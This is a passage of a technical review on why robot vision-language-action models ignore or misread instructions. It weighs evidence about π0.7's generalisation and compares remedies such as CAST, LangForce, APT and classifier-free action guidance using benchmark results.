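Coaching can also produce training data. After coaching the robot several times, the team trained the second policy to supply the same kinds of steps itself. On five tasks, the robot then performed about as well without a coach as with one. The tasks were no longer new to the whole system, but nobody had steered the arm through them. This could be a major practical advantage, because describing the steps takes no special equipment or skill at controlling a robot.

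The wording of an instruction can affect success as much as the number of steps. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that one task failed repeatedly with an imprecise prompt and succeeded when the researchers described each step separately. According to Ashwin Balakrishna, a researcher involved in the tests, repeatedly rewording the prompt raised the success rate without new data or changes to the model.

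This is encouraging for users, who can try another sentence when the first one fails. But testers who choose the wording after seeing the results can overestimate the success rate. Suppose ten prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and a tester tries each of them ten times. On average, the highest-scoring prompt will succeed in about 74% of its ten trials by luck alone. To measure success on new instructions, testers have to fix the wording in advance or run fresh trials with the prompt they select.

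### Whether the air fryer was a new task

Physical Intelligence searched its training data for anything that might have taught π0.7 about air fryers. It found two of its own recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer. One was labelled "push the frying basket into the airfryer", and the other's label was about placing the basket at the far left of the counter. It also found relevant footage in DROID, an open-source dataset recorded with a different robot arm. The company considers these recordings quite different from what its robot did in the test.

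The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. The DROID arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which has almost the same structure as loading a sweet potato. The Decoder compares this to the dispute about data contamination in language models, where a system may appear to solve a new problem because its training data included a very similar one.

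Ai and colleagues had already addressed this objection in their paper. They say that with so much data it is practically impossible to be certain which tasks are new, and that π0.7 may be "remixing" skills from elsewhere, which they take to be the meaning of compositional generalisation. They add that the distinction matters little in practice, as long as a user can get the robot to do the task without collecting new demonstrations.

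Their definition is reasonable. The sweet potato, the kitchen and the robot all differed from the DROID recording, so loading the air fryer was at least a new combination. But it was not a wholly new skill, and the recordings make the success less surprising. The distinction also matters for predicting what the robot can do next. If it needs a recording that closely resembles each new task, it may fail with an appliance that appears nowhere in its data. It has a better chance if it has learned how drawers, doors and baskets work in general.

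The most direct way to find out would be to delete every air-fryer recording, retrain the model and repeat the test. Ai and colleagues ran a broader version of this experiment. They trained one model without the 20% of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. They tested both on short tasks for which they had not deliberately collected data, drawn from a group that included pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones with a cloth.

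Removing the varied data reduced performance much more. Both models were trained on the same amount of data, so this is good evidence that the variety of tasks matters as well as the quantity of data. It does not settle the dispute, because the varied data may have helped either by teaching general skills or by including tasks close to the test tasks.

π0.7 learned from recordings of older models' trials, but the company excluded any that came from tests of generalisation so that the model could not learn a test task from a predecessor's attempts at it.

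### Tests run by the developer

A developer's own trials can show that a task is possible. If π0.7 loads an air fryer once with coaching, a vision-language-action model can do it, whatever the average success rate. The trials also help compare models from the same company, since the tasks and scoring rules are the same. They are less informative about why a model improved, because π0.7 differs from π0.5 in its data, memory and prompt, and in some tests it also used an image generator.

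They are much weaker evidence of how often the robot would succeed elsewhere. The company chose the tasks and decided what counted as success. Clubic points out that there was no common method for checking π0.7's performance independently, and that each team uses its own test conditions and criteria. Because the robots and tasks also differ, π0.7's 60% to 80% on new tasks cannot be ranked against RT-1's 76% on new pairings, or against the 59% that Generalist AI reports for GEN-1.5 on tasks specified by a demonstration.

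Small samples add to the uncertainty. A laboratory needs about 80 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 60%. If every trial takes five minutes, as the longest of the coached tasks can, one comparison takes more than 13 hours of robot time, not counting the time needed to reset the kitchen.

Independent tests require access to the model. Physical Intelligence released the weights of π0 in February 2025, which allowed other groups to study it. In October 2026 the company began offering its latest models through an online service, with a waiting list, for customers to fine-tune and run on their own robots. An outside laboratory with access could choose its own instructions and score the trials itself, but it would need the training data, or the company's help in searching it, to tell which instructions were new.

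## Attempts to make robots follow instructions better

If changing one factor lets a robot follow instructions it used to ignore, that factor was part of the problem. But most remedies change several factors at once, so the controls that separate their effects matter as much as the improvement. Some researchers have changed the training data, others have changed how the policy learns from the data, and one method changes only how the robot uses a trained policy.

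### More labels and more alternatives

DIAL, the system in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (2022), was an early attempt to enrich robot data by using a vision-language model (VLM) to supply instructions for existing recordings. These labels save annotators' time and give the policy more varied descriptions of the robot's actions. But they describe only what the robot did, so extra labels don't add tasks to a scene that has only one.

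Pooling datasets has a similar weakness. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts to limited variety within each dataset in a large collection and to wide differences between the datasets. Suppose one laboratory records only table-wiping in its kitchen and another records only drawer-opening in a different kitchen. The kitchen always identifies the task, so the scene leaves no uncertainty about which task to do. If each laboratory splits the same number of recordings evenly between the two tasks, the scene leaves one bit of uncertainty, which only the instruction can resolve.

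Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, created this kind of uncertainty without recording anything new. They generated instructions for things the robot could have done but did not, mainly for a wheeled robot:

1. A program cuts each recording wherever the robot's heading changes quickly, and labels each piece with one of six commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. A small policy learns to carry out the six commands. It is unlikely to ignore them, because each command corresponds closely to one movement whatever the camera shows.
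3. At each cut, a large VLM receives the image and a description of what the robot did, and proposes an alternative. If the robot turned right towards a hallway, the VLM might propose going to a door instead and pair this with "turn left".
4. The small policy generates the left turn, which becomes an alternative ending to the recording.
5. A vision-language-action model trains on the real and alternative endings together.

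The same image now appears with several instructions, each of which requires a different movement. Glossop and colleagues motivate the method with a lower bound on the information that actions carry about the instruction ℓ once the observation o is known:

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

Here c is the simple command. If only the recorded turn is available, both terms are zero. With three equally common commands, each paired with its own instruction, the bound is log₂ 3 − 0, or about 1.6 bits. If all three endings had the instruction "keep moving", the second term would also be 1.6 bits and the bound would be zero, so the new instructions have to be specific.

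On 27 prompts in three places, the resulting policy beat those trained without CAST by 27%. Glossop and colleagues say it doubled the success rate, so the 27% is presumably a difference in percentage points. A robot arm that picked up objects among distractors improved by the same amount. These gains are good evidence that missing alternatives were part of the problem. However, CAST also adds many new sentences, and a comparison with the original data cannot show how much the wider vocabulary contributed. The small policy learned its movements from the original recordings, so the method finds new uses for those movements without teaching new skills.

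### Rewarding the policy for using the instruction

Lian and colleagues agree that ambiguous scenes are the fundamental solution, but collecting or relabelling so much data is expensive. Their system, LangForce, keeps the existing data and adds a term to the training objective. The term comes from an identity that follows from Bayes' rule, with v for the camera image:

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

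The left side measures how much the instruction raises the probability of the action, and the right side measures how much seeing the action as well as the image raises the probability of the instruction. Suppose the image alone gives the correct instruction a probability of 0.5, and the action raises it to 0.8. The score is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the image alone already gives 0.99, the score cannot exceed log(1/0.99) = 0.01. The objective therefore provides little reward in scenes where the image reveals the task, which are the scenes that cause the shortcut.

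To estimate these quantities, Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens, called queries, to the VLM's input. The network that produces the movements receives only the VLM's output for the queries. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the order of the input determines what the queries contain.

1. With the order image, queries, instruction, the queries depend on the image alone. The action network learns which movements are likely in the scene, and this part of the training leaves the VLM unchanged.
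2. With the order image, instruction, queries, the queries depend on both. The action network learns the normal policy, which is the only one the robot uses afterwards.
3. In the first order, the instruction comes after the queries, so the VLM can also try to predict it from them. Training rewards the VLM for predicting the instruction better than it would from the image alone.

The last step does not quite match the identity. In the first order, the queries depend only on the image, so they cannot contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. The extra term may instead help by continuing to train the VLM to predict sentences. Lian and colleagues show that after ordinary fine-tuning, the model wrote gibberish in response to a mathematical question, while LangForce could still answer.

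LangForce raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% in the SimplerEnv simulator and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. Adding the queries without the new objective reached only 57.5% in SimplerEnv, so the objective accounts for most of that gain. Neither benchmark mainly tests new instructions. On a real arm trained with blocks of other colours, LangForce put an unfamiliar red block in a box in 9 of 30 trials, while the same model without it succeeded in 2. π0.5, the best alternative, succeeded in 7 of 30, so LangForce's lead over it could be due to chance.

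### Learning to move before learning language

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, blame an imbalance in the data. A recording with 300 images also has 300 actions but only one instruction. The effective imbalance is smaller, since neighbouring images are nearly identical. Their system, BayesVLA, splits the policy into the two factors of the Bayesian account, which actions are likely in the scene and which fit the instruction, and trains them one after the other.

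BayesVLA reaches for an object by using AnyGrasp, an existing model trained on a large collection of grasps, to propose feasible grasps for the objects in view. A second network then scores the proposals against the instruction. Once the gripper has made contact, another network proposes trajectories for actions such as placing or pouring, and the instruction again determines the choice among them. The networks that make the proposals stay frozen while the system learns to use language.

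AnyGrasp has no record of which object was the target in a particular training scene, so it should favour the soup and the tomato sauce about equally. In the earlier calculation with those two objects, an even prior lowered the chance of wrongly taking the soup from 68% to 10%, even though the policy interpreted the words no better. Xu and colleagues report that their method generalises better than existing methods to unseen instructions, objects and environments. But AnyGrasp is also good at grasping unfamiliar objects, so the separation may not explain all of the improvement.

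*APT*, by some of the same researchers, drops the division at the moment of contact, which is hard to apply to varied datasets. It applies the idea to the usual design, in which a VLM feeds an action expert. This expert is a separate network that generates the movements. The VLM normally starts with knowledge from the web, while the action expert starts with random weights. *APT* argues that the untrained expert soon learns to rely on the picture, and that its errors then damage the VLM's knowledge of language as the two train together.

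1. The action expert first trains on half of a large collection of robot recordings, with the VLM frozen and every instruction hidden. It learns which movements are plausible in a scene.
2. The researchers double the number of layers in the expert and reveal the instructions. Learned gates control how strongly the VLM's features affect each layer. The policy then trains on the whole collection.
3. The policy trains further on demonstrations of the tasks in the test, with instructions.

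The first stage of *APT* surprisingly helps, even though it trains the habit that makes policies ignore language. Fang and colleagues made π0.5 much worse by randomly deleting instructions during fine-tuning. The results probably differ because they deleted instructions while training on a small dataset in which most scenes had one task, whereas *APT* hides them only in the first stage, which uses broad data.

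A simulated pick-and-place experiment tests the explanation directly, because it varies the first stage separately from the protection of the VLM. "Protected" means that errors from the action expert could not alter the VLM. The scores are success rates, in per cent:

| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert starts untrained, VLM trains with it | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
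| Expert starts untrained, VLM protected | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Expert pretrained, VLM protected | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Expert pretrained, VLM trains with it | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

Protecting the VLM barely changed the score for new objects and lowered it for new containers, so damage to the VLM cannot be the whole explanation. Pretraining the expert helped whether or not the VLM was protected. This is the best evidence that the expert's starting point matters, since comparisons with π0.5 also involve a different VLM and training data.

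*APT* also compares several policies on LIBERO-PRO, including LangForce. These are averages over the four suites:

| Policy | New task in a familiar scene | Familiar task, objects moved |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1% | 21% |
| LangForce | 21% | 7% |
| APT, VLM protected | 18% | 20% |
| APT, VLM trains too | 28% | 27% |

LangForce followed more of the new instructions than π0.5 but did worse when objects moved. *APT* suggests that LangForce makes the policy rely too much on the words and too little on the picture. The gains over π0.5 depend heavily on which figures are used for it, though. The figures in *HarnessPAI* average 30% on new tasks in the Spatial, Object and Goal scenes, where the best version of APT averages 33%, so most of the improvement disappears if those figures are right.

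On a real arm, with new objects and sometimes new containers or surroundings, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 trials and π0.5 in 36. With familiar objects, APT succeeded in 29 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 27. Both policies did well on two familiar tasks when the instructions came one at a time, even if they were reworded. When one prompt contained both tasks, APT still did well, but π0.5 nearly always failed, typically by trying to put every object in the storage box from the first task.

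### Encoding the sentence without the picture

A policy can also fail on a paraphrase because the wording disturbs its movements, even when it has identified the right task. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for the point of failure in VLA-Adapter, a small vision-language-action model. They ran the model from the same state on an instruction it was trained on and on a paraphrase of it. They then copied the vision-language model's output for the trained wording into the paraphrase run, just before the last block of the action network. Success on the paraphrases rose from 60% to 96%.

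Yin and Zhang conclude that the VLM had preserved the right task when it processed the paraphrase, but the experiment cannot show this because the copied output came from the trained wording. Another of their experiments is more convincing. Using eight tasks, they estimated 32 ways in which the VLM's output typically shifts when the wording changes, then removed these shifts from its output for paraphrases of two other tasks. This brought the robot's movements closer to those for the trained wording, while removing 32 random components did not. In a further 20 trials, removing the shifts raised success from 55% to 90%. The remaining output must therefore have contained enough information to identify the task.

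Their remedy, Grounded Semantic Re-Binding, separates the instruction from the image until later in the network:

1. T5, a frozen text encoder, converts the instruction into features without access to the image.
2. The VLM still processes the image, but its text input is always "perform the task", so it no longer supplies any information about the instruction.
3. The policy combines T5's features with the image and the robot's joint readings.
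4. The action network starts again from random weights and learns from the original demonstrations, without paraphrases.

On *LIBERO-Para*, this raised VLA-Adapter's success rate from 46.8% to 70.9%. When Yin and Zhang added T5 but left the real instruction in the VLM's input, the rate was only 47.3%. When they gave the two encoders conflicting instructions, the policy mostly followed the VLM's. T5 therefore helped only when the policy couldn't rely on the VLM for the instruction. The full method also raised the success rate of SmolVLA, another small model, from 4.5% to 49.1%. π0.5 already handled paraphrases well, so Yin and Zhang kept its original instruction and added T5's features, which raised its success rate only from 73.6% to 75.6%.

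ParaVLA is a small policy that processes text and images separately until the action network. It succeeded in 92% of trials with the instructions it was trained on, 91% with one paraphrase of each, and 72.5% on the more varied *LIBERO-Para*. When T5, which processes ParaVLA's text, was replaced with the text-processing part of a vision-language model, success with the single paraphrases fell to 41%.

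These results support a different explanation from *APT*'s, since Yin and Zhang deliberately gave the action network random weights and still obtained large gains. The two explanations are compatible, because every paraphrase requires a movement that the policy already performs in the same scene, while *APT* tests new objects and new choices. A policy could recognise any rewording of its ten tasks and still be unable to carry out an eleventh. A pilot on a real arm adds little evidence about wording, because the unmodified VLA-Adapter scored 0% even with the trained instructions. The modified version scored 50% with trained instructions and 40% with paraphrases.

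### Amplifying the instruction's effect

Fang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, leaves the trained policy unchanged. It adapts classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes image generators follow their prompts more closely. For each short sequence of movements, the robot computes one action with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

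With ω = 0 the robot acts on the scene alone, and with ω = 1 it follows the ordinary policy. Values above 1 strengthen the instruction's effect.

An invented one-dimensional example shows what this does. The gripper is between the soup, 4 cm to its right, and the tomato sauce, 2 cm to its left, and rightward movement is positive. Without an instruction, the policy moves towards the soup, so a_uncond = 4. When a user asks for the sauce, the policy's tendency to move towards the soup and the effect of the instruction cancel out, so a_cond = 0.

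- With ω = 1, the gripper stays where it is.
- With ω = 1.5, it moves 4 + 1.5 × (0 − 4) = −2, and reaches the sauce.
- With ω = 3, it moves 4 + 3 × (0 − 4) = −8, and overshoots by 6 cm.

Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on the scene. They found that larger values further reduced reliance on the shortcut but made the movements less accurate.

The prediction without an instruction can come from the same policy with a blank instruction, which requires no training, or from a separate model trained on images and actions alone. The separate model generally worked better. These are the LIBERO-CF results without guidance and with guidance from the separate model:

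| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% → 11.3% | 0.4% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 41.0% |
| π0 | 28.8% → 37.3% | 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% → 46.3% | 13.2% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 36.2% |

Guidance raised π0.5's grounding by 15.5 percentage points and its success rate by 8.5, but the policy still failed at almost four-fifths of the new tasks. It completed the old task 24.7 points less often, so guidance was much better at stopping the policy from repeating the old task than at producing the right movement for the new one. The version of guidance with a blank instruction raised π0.5's success rate only to 16.8%.

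On a real robot arm running π0.5, guidance from a separate model raised the grounding rate by 9.4 points and the success rate by 17.2 points on average. Success probably rose more because some tasks differed only in where to put a cup, which the grounding rate does not measure. On those tasks, success rose by 36.7 points.

Fang and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations for four of the less familiar real-robot tasks. The totals over ten trials of each task were:

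| Demonstrations of each task | π0.5 | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

A second demonstration helped about as much as guidance did. With no demonstrations, guidance improved only the task of putting the cup on a plate, and the other three stayed at zero. This supports Fang and colleagues' view that guidance cannot create a skill the policy lacks. The separate model used for guidance also almost doubles the memory required and raises the computing time for each sequence of movements from 80 to about 133 milliseconds.

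### The same remedies on RoboFollow

Guo and colleagues tested several remedies on RoboFollow's object-property tasks, where sixteen tasks share one scene. Each policy was fine-tuned on 800 demonstrations. The table gives intent scores, which measure whether the robot chose the right thing to do, in per cent:

| Policy | Trained conditions | Objects swapped | New descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
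| π0.5 | 93.6 | 75.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| π0.5, guidance with ω = 1.2 | 55.9 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| π0.5, guidance with ω = 1.5 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 28.6 | 24.6 |
| Qwen-GR00T | 67.9 | 6.3 | 31.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-GR00T, general questions | 60.1 | 3.5 | 26.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen-GR00T, questions about the scene | 68.2 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-GR00T, both kinds of question | 66.6 | 2.9 | 30.8 | 0.0 |
| LangForce | 65.1 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 |

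Qwen-GR00T combines an action network with Qwen3-VL, the VLM that had answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene. It did worse than π0.5 at every level, but this doesn't show that a better VLM is useless, because Qwen-GR00T had not learned the training tasks nearly as well and π0.5 had been trained on far more robot data. The result does show that a VLM can describe a scene correctly while the policy built on it chooses the wrong object. Guo and colleagues saw the same gap in π0.5, which acted incorrectly in about half of the trials related to questions that its own VLM had answered correctly.

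Question-answering co-training mixes questions about images into the robot training to preserve the VLM's ability to interpret images. None of the three sets of questions improved performance on new descriptions. Guo and colleagues describe LangForce's effect as marginal, but it scored 12.5 points lower on new descriptions than Qwen-GR00T, the design it builds on.

Guidance even lowered π0.5's score on trained tasks, probably because the policy's prediction without an instruction was unstable. That prediction is stable in a scene with one habitual task, but with sixteen tasks it could be the movement for any of them. Suppose the correct movement is 4 cm to the right and the policy already predicts it when given the instruction, so a_cond = 4. If the prediction without an instruction is the movement for a different task, 4 cm to the left, then a = −4 + 1.5 × (4 − (−4)) = 8. The gripper overshoots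 by 4 cm, although the policy would have been correct without guidance. Guo and colleagues give essentially this explanation, which makes their result compatible with Fang and colleagues' gains in scenes that had one dominant task.

LangForce's results may differ for a similar reason. Its objective strengthens the dependence of actions on instructions, but in RoboFollow a policy already needs the instruction to tell the training tasks apart. Guo and colleagues add that nothing in the method teaches the policy how meanings combine. The amount of training data also differed. Lian and colleagues trained LangForce for SimplerEnv on two large collections of real recordings, while Guo and colleagues used 800 demonstrations with almost fixed layouts.

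The remedies' own tests also involved different kinds of novelty:

| Remedy | What was new in its tests |
|---|---|
| Grounded Semantic Re-Binding | The wording of a trained task |
| LangForce | Mainly the look of the scene, and in one test the colour of a block |
| Counterfactual Action Guidance | The object or destination, in a scene with a strong habit |
| APT | The objects, containers and surroundings |

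RoboFollow's new descriptions instead recombine familiar words in a scene that already has many possible tasks. A remedy for the vision shortcut has little to correct there, so the shortcut may still be important elsewhere even though the remedy failed. But the failure shows that removing the shortcut is not enough to make a policy understand new combinations.

Guo and colleagues did not test CAST, BayesVLA, APT or Grounded Semantic Re-Binding, although Yin and Zhang also co-wrote RoboFollow. Testing APT would be especially useful because its pick-and-place tests already varied the layout and the instruction, so its gains there are less likely to come from removing a habit tied to one scene.
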